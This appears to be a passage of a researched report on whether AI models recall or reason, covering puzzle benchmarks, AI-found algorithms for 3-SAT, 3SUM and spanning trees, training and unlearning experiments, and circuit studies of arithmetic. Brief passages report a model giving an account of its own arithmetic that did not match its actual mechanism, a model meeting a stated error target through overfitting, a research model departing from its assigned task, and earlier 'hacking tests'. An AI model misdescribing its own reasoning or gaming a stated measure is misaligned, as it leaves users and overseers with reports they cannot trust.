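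The second, more embarrassing objection was that Apple had counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that a boat with *k* places is enough only if *k* is at least 4 or there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs. With three places, the limit is five pairs, but Apple had tested six and more.

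Apple's researchers replied that most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. That is a fair answer to both objections. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish 11 moves with 99% probability and 1,023 moves with about 36%, so occasional slips can't explain the River Crossing failures.

The number of moves also doesn't explain the differences between puzzles. According to *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), Checkers Jumping takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 120 for *N* = 10. The Tower of Hanoi needs far more, yet the models failed earlier on Checkers Jumping. Apple's researchers note that Checkers Jumping also seems less familiar to the models. This is consistent with recall, but the puzzles differ in other ways. A simple repeating rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas River Crossing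 requires a solver to search and back out of dead ends.

Apple's researchers also put the solution method in the prompt, and it did not help. They found the same with Checkers Jumping, so the result does not depend on models already knowing the method for the Tower of Hanoi. The models had trouble carrying out the steps, a weakness that has little to do with whether they recall a method or derive one. A person who fully understands the Tower of Hanoi would probably also slip somewhere while writing out 1,023 moves by hand.

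Models also do worse on long programs. Under normal rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 99% on Marinov and colleagues' short programs and 89% on machine-generated ones with a median of 786 lines. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked for a complete step-by-step record of a program's execution, the best model scored 35%.

A programmer would not write out the moves at all. This function prints them for any number of discs:

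```python
def hanoi(n, source, spare, target):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, target, spare)
        print(source, "to", target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, source, target)
```

A coding assistant that can run programs, like the ones that generated Brainfuck, could run this function and copy out the result. The length of the answer would no longer be an obstacle, but the puzzle would then test little besides retrieval, because the function is in many textbooks.

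## Have models found algorithms that nobody had published?

The solution to an open research problem is not in any book, paper or repository, unlike the Tower of Hanoi function. If a model solves a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades, it can't have recalled the answer, although it may have built the answer from known parts, as with new contest problems.

### AlphaEvolve and FormulaOne

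In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. Gemini models propose changes, the evaluator scores each new version, and the system puts the best versions into later prompts so the models can build on them.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The models can't have recalled a method that nobody had published, but their success depended heavily on the evaluator, which discarded failed attempts.

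FormulaOne, a set of algorithmic problems from the company AAI, came out two months later. In a typical problem, the model must write a program that totals up all the sets of points that obey some rule in a tree-like network. The general technique is standard, but adapting it to a particular rule takes many careful steps of reasoning. OpenAI's o3 solved fewer than 1% of the hard problems, even with ten attempts at each and worked examples in the prompt. That score dates from mid-2025 and is a poor guide to current models.

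The FormulaOne paper also noted that some of the benchmark's problems were tied to the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. Solving one of them with a program much faster than the known ones would have disproved the hypothesis. In October 2026, models disproved it in a different way.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition has at most three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions.

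With *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices to try. In August 2026 the fastest known method took about 1.307^*n* steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems. For 100 variables, that is about 400 billion steps instead of 10^30, but each extra variable multiplies the work by 1.307.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that some such multiplication is unavoidable. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarises it as the claim that the worst-case time is exponential. More exactly, the hypothesis was that for some number *c* greater than 1, every method needs at least *c*^*n* steps on its worst inputs. The strong version makes a similar claim about conditions with more alternatives, and it is false if the ordinary version is false. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed one of the two.

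Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. In 2^o(*n*), the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If the exponent were the square root of *n*, for example, going from 100 variables to 10,000 would raise it from 10 to 100, rather than from 100 to 10,000. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. It doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because a running time of this kind can still grow faster than any fixed power of *n*.

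An internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The proof was checked with Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The paper's host page labels the text as primarily AI-generated and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts".

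An internal OpenAI model found its own refutation, which the company announced on 26 October, also with a formal proof in Lean. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that people still have to check what a formal statement means. A smaller form of the oracle problem remains, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is the one people care about.

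In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result. Its bound is somewhat weaker than the original paper's but still enough to refute the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Szeider also worked out that OpenAI's algorithm tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (conditions). That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could ever hold an input large enough for the algorithm's new method to help.

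### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points by the textbook method. Decades of work had produced only small savings on both. Researchers came to assume that no method could lower either exponent, and they used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

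*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the running-time exponent of 3SUM to 1.9992 and that of APSP to 2.9995, for whole numbers of reasonable size.

Claude found the underlying algorithm while working on something else. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on the assumption that a related problem is hard. Instead, the model developed an algorithm for that problem, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. The session used 16 million output tokens and, again, had no human input.

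Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. They simplified it, replaced one of the model's steps with published results, and found further uses for it, including a version that answers questions about single pairs of items as they arrive. After they finished the paper, an internal Anthropic model used Lean to check the main results and every earlier result those depend on.

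### How the new method saves work

The core of the algorithm solves a problem that looks unrelated, which is to count how many clubs each pair of people on a long list has in common. The people come from two groups of *N* each, and there is a much smaller number of clubs, *D*. Each pair has one person from each group, and the list contains at most *N*²/√*D* of the *N*² possible pairs.

The table compares three ways to answer. Its last column gives the number of steps divided by the number of possible pairs for a million clubs, ignoring constant factors.

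| Method | Steps | Steps per possible pair |
|---|---|---|
| Check every club for each listed pair | *N*²√*D* | 1,000 |
| Find the answers for all pairs with older matrix methods | about *N*² | about 1 |
| New method | *N*²/*D*^0.063 | about 0.42 |

Each group's memberships form a matrix of zeros and ones. Multiplying the two matrices gives a table of how many clubs each pair shares. The older fast methods compute the whole table, even if most of it is unnecessary.

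Strassen's method shows how a calculation might skip the unnecessary part. Call the entries of the first 2×2 matrix a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁ and a₂₂, with the row number first, and use b for the second matrix. Two of his seven products are:

S₃ = a₁₁ × (b₁₂ − b₂₂)

S₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) × b₂₂

Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the top-right entry of the answer. Anyone who needs only that entry can skip the other five products. In a large matrix the entries are blocks, so each product is a smaller matrix multiplication with seven products of its own. Skipping a product at an early level also skips all the smaller products needed to compute it.

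This idea doesn't help much with most known methods, because the requested entries may be scattered across the table and together can require nearly every branch. The new algorithm uses a different identity, which computes two small matrix products at once with ten multiplications. Arnold Schönhage published the identity in 1981, and Don Coppersmith built it into a method for long, thin matrices in 1982.

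When the method applies this identity repeatedly, each entry of the answer uses one final multiplication that no other entry uses, and it shares all its other multiplications with many entries. Leaving out most of the entries removes a large number of these unshared multiplications, and the work of the shared ones is divided among the entries that remain. The additions that prepare each multiplication involve only one of the two matrices, so the algorithm can do them once for each block and reuse the results. Much of the analysis is a proof that the work saved outweighs the work that remains.

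Earlier researchers had already published ways to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into versions of the club problem. They meant this as evidence that the club problem was hard, since a fast method for it would also give a fast method for 3SUM, which few people thought possible. Now that a fast method exists, the same conversions give fast methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and dozens of related problems.

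The gain has no practical use yet. Going from *n*² to *n*^1.9992 halves the work only when *n*^0.0008 = 2, which requires a list of about 10^376 numbers. Even this estimate ignores the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous.

### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that joins all the towns is a minimum spanning tree. Any method has to read all *m* prices, so the best conceivable running time is proportional to *m*, or linear.

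Algorithms had come very close to linear time without using randomness. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois list a 1995 method that uses random choices and takes linear time on average, and a method without randomness that Bernard Chazelle published in 2000. Chazelle's running time is *m* multiplied by a quantity that grows extremely slowly. Cristian notes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that this quantity is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. The open question was whether a method without randomness could eliminate that quantity.

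In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) proved in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* that a deterministic algorithm can find a minimum spanning tree in linear time. According to a blog post by the theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three, who are specialists in the subject, verified, simplified and clarified the argument themselves.

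In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that is as fast as any non-random method that works by comparing prices, up to a constant factor. They proved this without knowing how fast their algorithm was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing prices, as the open question required, then the 2002 algorithm has always run in linear time. A model could have recited that algorithm, but nobody had published a proof that it was linear.

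### Could the solutions have been published after all?

The argument from unpublished solutions fails if the solutions had in fact been published, and people have overlooked published solutions before. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the news site Live in the Future, Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of those problems, showed that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Bloom had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of the solutions.

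That explanation is hard to believe for the results of autumn 2026. A refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis or the 3SUM conjecture would have undermined a large body of research, and specialists would have noticed. This reasoning is weaker for less famous problems, so each problem in a long list of newly solved minor ones needs its own literature search.

### How much is recombination?

Even if a model did not recite a new algorithm, it may have retrieved some or all of the parts. In the 3SUM work, the main ingredients date from 1969, 1981 and 1982, and the conversions come from later papers. On a strict view, the model only combined known pieces.

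But this seems to have been difficult. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who are leading experts on matrix multiplication, mention in a footnote that they had already tried approaches of this kind with other identities, without success. They had much of the same general idea, so the missing step was to see that Schönhage's identity had the right properties and to prove that the savings survive. No stored solution contained that step, so it counts as synthesis by this report's definition, even though most of the parts were retrieved.

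Mathematicians said similar things about an earlier result, an OpenAI model's disproof in May 2026 of a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics work, saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". He compared it to an excellent mathematician carrying out a plan. The model used known tools, but their use on this problem appeared to be new.

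Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, suggested another reason why people had missed it: experts had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. The same may apply to the algorithms, since many researchers regarded the club problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. A researcher might lose a year to a problem that looks hopeless, whereas a company can afford to run a model on it. Some of the models' success may therefore come from trying things that few people thought worth trying. That can't be the whole explanation, because Alman and Vassilevska Williams did try.

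Opinions differ more about OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The proof was among 372 results that the company released on 6 October. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She describes the paper as almost unreadable without AI help and says that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". Her description suggests that the proof is far from a familiar template, though this was her first impression on the night of the release.

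Other results are more ordinary, combining a known algorithm with a new idea. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) presents a method for building approximate spanning trees on many computers at once, based on ideas developed in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra. The method starts from Prim's algorithm, a textbook procedure that grows a tree by repeatedly adding the shortest available link. Each computer runs it on a small part of the data, and a new stopping rule halts the run before it can choose a link that the full algorithm would not. Without that rule, the computers could choose links that don't belong to the same tree.

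The timing of the 3-SAT results also suggests that the answer was within reach of existing tools, since models at two companies independently found refutations in the same period. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. However, a company that has been holding back a result may publish it when a rival does, so release dates are weak evidence of when the results were found.

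### Failed attempts and unreleased models

The figures of 14 million tokens for the 3-SAT algorithm and 16 million for 3SUM cover only the two successful sessions. In its accounts of the discoveries, Anthropic doesn't report how many other sessions failed. Readers also can't judge a model's reliability from a count of 372 successes without knowing how many problems it attempted. If a company tries 5,000 open problems and its model solves 2% of them, it can announce 100 discoveries, but a researcher who brings one problem to the same model probably won't get a solution.

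Failed attempts don't weaken the case against recitation, because a correct proof of an unpublished result is still unpublished however many runs came before it. They do matter for estimating the chance of success on the next problem, and a fixed set of problems is more useful for that. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. FormulaOne has the same advantage, because its score includes the problems a model fails.

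The most famous results also came from models that programmers don't use. Internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI produced the 3-SAT and 3SUM algorithms, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked with the public version of Claude only afterwards. The strongest models also don't necessarily write the clearest explanations. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow judges that Claude writes up proofs better than the unreleased OpenAI model, though it may be worse at finding them.

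The spanning tree algorithm is an exception, because people outside OpenAI can use GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) tested the same model on unsolved planning problems, such as scheduling and packing, from public collections. One agent worked on each problem for about 30 minutes and was prompted to design specialised algorithms. Rybin reports that the model beat all existing software at finding solutions and proving them optimal. Ten of the problems came from a collection on which nine years of work had failed to find the best answer or prove that it was the best.

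These results are closer to practical programming, but they are weaker evidence against recall. The model could search the internet, and Rybin found that the best solutions to a few of the problems were already in the literature. He also chose the problems himself. Still, the model finished most of them in half an hour, so it must have done much more than look things up.

### What this means for routine work

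An open problem in theoretical computer science is stated precisely, and experts or a proof checker can judge the answer, whereas a programmer's request is often vaguer. In another of Rybin's experiments, he gave the model a small neural network for recognising pictures and asked it to minimise a stated error measure. The resulting network labelled every training picture correctly but only 70% of new pictures, compared with 85% for ordinary training. The model had followed the prompt, but someone who wants a useful picture classifier would have meant it to work well on new pictures.

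The 3-SAT session also used about 260 times as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each difficult program in the hacking tests described earlier. An assistant that writes a unit test in a few seconds has no time for such a search, and even a model capable of synthesis may reuse a familiar template when the task resembles one.

Often it should. Although the 3SUM record has fallen, this is still roughly the function that a programmer needs:

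```python
def has_zero_triple(numbers):
    numbers = sorted(numbers)
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        low, high = i + 1, len(numbers) - 1
        while low < high:
            total = numbers[i] + numbers[low] + numbers[high]
            if total == 0:
                return True
            if total < 0:
                low += 1
            else:
                high -= 1
    return False
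```

It takes about *n*² steps and is faster than the new algorithm on any list that a computer can store. As with touching intervals, the right result for some inputs depends on the specification. The function returns `False` for `[-2, 1]` because it uses each number at most once. If the specification allows a number to be used twice, the right answer is `True`, because −2 + 1 + 1 = 0.

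## What do training experiments and studies of model internals show about recall and reasoning?

A model that writes the textbook function for finding three numbers that sum to zero may have remembered it or worked it out, and the code looks the same either way. Testing models on new, altered and unsolved problems rules out some explanations, but researchers still can't tell from a correct answer how the model reached it. They can learn more by controlling what a model is trained on, or by tracing an answer back to training documents and to steps inside the network.

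### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

A model might learn new methods from reinforcement learning, or it might only learn to use its existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. They used pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with independent probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

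1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at every problem. On average, it solves 1% of the problems with one attempt at each and 72% with 128. If training then makes it solve half the problems every time and the other half never, it solves 50% however many attempts it gets. The trained model is far more useful, but the original could solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

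Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original version of a model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses can't explain the programming results, because a program had to pass every unit test. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more reliable without adding new reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

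The way developers reward models may explain part of this. If only complete solutions earn a reward, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

### Puzzles in an invented language

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to get around that obstacle in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on a 2010 computer game in which factories sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote 14 families of new puzzles, so the models could not have seen solutions. In one family, HAS, the factory must accept every tape that contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

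Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion weights, solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 HAS puzzles, rewarding each program at first for the share of tests it passed and later only for passing all of them. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model solved all 100 puzzles held back for testing.

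Training had clearly added something, but the test puzzles came from the same family as the training puzzles, and the central idea may not have been new to the model. The finite automaton, a standard textbook machine, can detect a sequence by tracking how much of it has appeared so far. The model may have recalled that idea and learned to express it in the new language. The same staged training failed on a harder family, PREPEND, where the model never wrote a fully correct program.

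DELTA also has a better test of unseen families, in which the model writes programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a container. Sun and colleagues trained the same model on basic versions of six families, each with one complication, such as gravity or a rotating container.

| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same families, basic | 70–85% |
| Same families, easy | 50–75% |
| Same families, medium | 15–50% |
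| Same families, hard | below 10% |
| Two complications combined | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion | near zero |

The model had almost never solved the combined problems before training, and its training included no such combinations. The new kinds of motion included balls that repeat the same path forever, which require a different approach. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills was fairly easy because a program can join two pieces of simulation code. By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that in mathematics, where it is less obvious how to join two skills, models trained on each skill separately usually failed on problems that needed both.

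Later studies also disagree about combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model solve chains of three to five problems only if the model had already trained on some two-problem chains. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models could learn to combine skills they already had, but their model had gone through ordinary pretraining and may have seen many combined examples there.

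### A model whose whole training is known

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed that doubt by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Its rules shorten strings of letters, so one rule might replace `ae` with `c` and another `bc` with `a`. The pretraining data contained chains of single steps like these but no shortcuts.

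The model then had to reduce longer strings to one letter, and received a reward if that letter was right. It could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. It learned to skip steps. For example, the two rules above turn `bae` into `bc` and then `a`, so replacing `bae` directly with `a` is a valid shortcut.

Before this training, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step against the rules and found that the model increasingly reused valid shortcuts. The model learned few shortcuts when its pretraining data seldom showed several shortening steps in a row, even if the total number of shortening steps was the same.

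They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits written in unfamiliar symbols. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels within 16 attempts. Before training, the model rarely solved any of them within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required. In seven of nine circuits, it correctly simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, which is valid because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false.

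These results show that reinforcement learning can sometimes add a procedure. They are compatible with Yue and colleagues' measurements, because the models in that study could already solve most of the problems occasionally, which made new procedures less necessary. The added procedures were also modest. The small model could already do every step of the long route and lacked only the space to write it out, so it learned to compress a method it already had.

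### Making a model forget an algorithm

Researchers can also remove knowledge and see whether a model can rebuild it. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained three models to stop revealing each of 20 well-known algorithms, a process called unlearning. For each algorithm, they then set programming tasks with time limits that called for it. The models could run code and revise their programs after feedback. The table shows the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

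| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, no model recovered any of nine of the algorithms, including Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. The gains from step-by-step hints suggest that the models could often write the code but couldn't find the idea behind it.

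Unlearning is imprecise, which makes both the successes and the failures hard to interpret. Gemma rebuilt Dijkstra's algorithm in 88% of attempts, but it may have retained part of the method, since about a quarter of its answers in Zhao and colleagues' memory checks still revealed something about the algorithm. Training Gemma to forget the Hungarian algorithm, a method for matching workers to jobs, cut its score on a general mathematics test from 82% to 53%. A loss that large could by itself explain a failure to rebuild an algorithm.

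A simpler experiment stopped the models from writing the algorithm's name, without changing their weights. Success rates fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points across four models, so the name evidently helps a model retrieve the method. But the models still solved the tasks at least once for 92.5% of the algorithms, so they could often reach the method without writing its name.

### Which training documents influence an answer?

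The exact way to measure a document's effect on an answer would be to train the model again without that document, which costs far too much to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model:

influence = −(∇*f*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*

Here *L* is the model's error on the document, *f* is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇ marks how each quantity changes with the model's weights. The minus sign is there because extra training on the document moves the weights in the direction that reduces *L*. *H* describes how the total training error curves around the current weights, and its inverse adjusts for how far each weight can move before the model gets worse at everything else. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

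In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from the company Cohere. For each model, they ranked five million training documents by their influence on 40 factual answers and 40 answers to simple mathematics problems. They then checked whether the 500 most influential documents for each answer contained that answer.

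| Model size | Answer found, factual questions | Answer found, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For the mathematics problems, the influential documents more often showed a method. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. For each of these, the larger model's top 100 documents included one that calculated a slope, either in code or with the formula (*y*₂ − *y*₁) ÷ (*x*₂ − *x*₁). A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that had different numbers. Factual questions mostly lacked this overlap.

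The five million documents were a sample of the training data, so a more specific source could have been outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sampled documents that contained answers to some of the arithmetic steps ranked low. They also did not account for the later fine-tuning.

They describe the models' approach as unlike retrieval, but by retrieval they mean looking up a stored answer. Under Maveli and colleagues' definitions, a model that applies a learned slope formula to new numbers is still retrieving a known method. The study is therefore good evidence against recitation on these problems, but weak evidence of synthesis. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) later found that starting a model on abstract procedural data improved its subsequent training on language, code and mathematics, which also suggests that models can learn methods apart from particular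 facts.

### How models do arithmetic

Circuit studies look for the parts of a network that produce an answer. Arithmetic is a convenient subject because a model could reach the answer in clearly different ways. It could memorise every sum, follow the method taught in school, or do something else.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B. They gave the model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activity with its activity during another problem, such as 21 + 17. The component mattered if this made the right answer much less likely. They found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to get most answers right.

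Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to certain last digits. No single rule produces 158, but many together make it more likely than nearby numbers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such a rule and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points from 95%.

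Anthropic's researchers found a more organised process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, while a parallel path uses a memorised table for single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school, which did not match the steps the researchers had found.

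The same table entry was active in very different texts. In one, the model predicted the year of a journal article from the volume number, 36, and the journal's founding around 1960. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the entry for the one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Part of the same mechanism also helped the model complete `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, where it used the intermediate result 9 to reach 27. At least in this case, the model calculated the expected value in an assertion and did not just recall it.

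The two accounts are more alike than their names suggest. A memorised table of single-digit sums is itself a heuristic, and both studies found models combining several partial answers. The studies differ mainly in how much order they found, which may partly reflect the tools they used. Nikankin and colleagues examined single neurons and sorted them into categories they had defined themselves. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the neurons with a larger set of more readable units, which only approximates the original model, and reported a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

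Networks of this type can also learn an exact method. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model only on addition and verified its whole procedure, including the edge cases. The heuristics in general-purpose models probably come from their training rather than from a limit of the design.

### Can recall and reasoning work together?

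In the arithmetic example, recall and reasoning are hard to separate. Claude remembered that adding 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5, but it had to combine that with an estimate to get 95. Similarly, a programmer who solves an unfamiliar problem by sorting a list and then searching it has reasoned, even though she remembered both techniques. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare their model's shortcuts to the way chess players learn to treat familiar patterns as single units.

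So remembered parts in a solution don't show that the model failed to reason. The complaint that models "only recombine" what they have seen is weak unless critics specify which combinations models can't produce. DELTA identifies such a limit. Its model combined two practised skills but could not simulate motion that required a different approach. This finding doesn't depend on how one defines reasoning.

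Other specific claims also hold. A model that reproduces a programmer's comment word for word has recited it, even if it can also solve new problems. If a model proves an unpublished result, the proof must include something the model did not retrieve whole, though most of its parts may be old.

The distinction between recall and reasoning is also still useful for predicting mistakes. In the interval-merging twin, where touching intervals must stay separate, a model can safely remember to sort the intervals first, but remembering `<=` produces a wrong program. The user needs the model to adjust the remembered part when the specification changes.

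### From small models to frontier models

Successes in small models tell us more about larger models than failures do. If reinforcement learning can build a new procedure in a model with four billion weights, it can probably do so in a larger one. But a small model's failure to reinvent Strassen's method is poor evidence about the models whose 3-SAT algorithms refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current systems have limited ability to invent foundational algorithms, but their unlearning experiments used models with at most 12 billion weights and can't support so broad a conclusion.

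A few results do cover a range of model sizes. *Composition-RL* (2026) compared ordinary reinforcement learning with training on pairs of joined problems, and tested the models on chains of three. Training on pairs raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Nikankin and colleagues found similar arithmetic heuristics in a model with 70 billion weights. In Ruis and colleagues' study, the larger model depended even less on individual documents for mathematics than the smaller one.

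Outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments on frontier models, because the experiments require the weights or the training data. The circuit studies cover only very short tasks. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. By comparison, the session that produced the 3-SAT algorithm ran to 14 million tokens. A model that writes out its work can follow the school method for addition on the page, even if it uses a rough estimate and a memorised table for each step.

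## Why is a good or bad test weak evidence of reasoning or recall?

Most people who use a coding assistant see only the finished test. They can't trace it to training documents or to steps inside the network, and several processes can produce the same line of code.

### Routes to good and bad tests

Several processes could produce a test that gives an interval-merging function the touching pair [1,2] and [2,3] and expects [1,3]. The model may remember a checklist of edge cases, such as empty lists, duplicates and values exactly at a limit, and write a test for each. It may remember this particular counterexample, which appears in several tutorials. It may also run many inputs through two versions of the program, one using `<` and the other `<=`, and keep an input on which they disagree. With endpoints limited to 1, 2 and 3, there are only three possible intervals and six ways to pick two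 of them (allowing repeats). The two versions disagree only on the touching pair, so even a crude search finds it quickly. Or the model may derive the test by working out what the specification's rule about touching intervals requires.

These routes can mix. A model might take the input from a checklist and then derive the expected result.

Bad tests have several causes too. The prompt may mislead the model, for example when it includes faulty code and the model writes a test that passes only if the fault is present. The model may choose the right input but the wrong expected result. The test may not compile, or may crash, as many did in the Java study by Shi and colleagues. Or the model may not have understood the task. A bad test is good evidence about the model's reasoning only in this last case.

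A model can fail to write a good test even when it understands the program being tested. In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues told models to write a random input generator and a slow but simple solution, then look for inputs on which that solution and the faulty program disagreed. On average, 35% of the attempts ended with an input that did not work as a counterexample. In 86% of those failures, the model's simple solution was wrong, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the model understood the faulty program. Models can also fail by producing illegal inputs. DeepSeek-R1 produced 45 of them for 324 programs when it answered directly, and none when it could run code.

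### What one test is worth

Bayes' rule says how much an observation should change someone's mind:

odds of reasoning afterwards = odds before × (rate under reasoning ÷ rate under recall)

The rates in this table are how often reasoning and recall would each lead to what the observer sees. All the numbers are invented for illustration, and each row starts by treating reasoning and recall as equally likely.

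| Observation | Rate under reasoning | Rate under recall | Probability of reasoning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good test of a familiar problem | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Bad test of a familiar problem | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Good test of a twin problem | 70% | 10% | 87.5% |
| Bad test of a twin problem | 30% | 90% | 25% |

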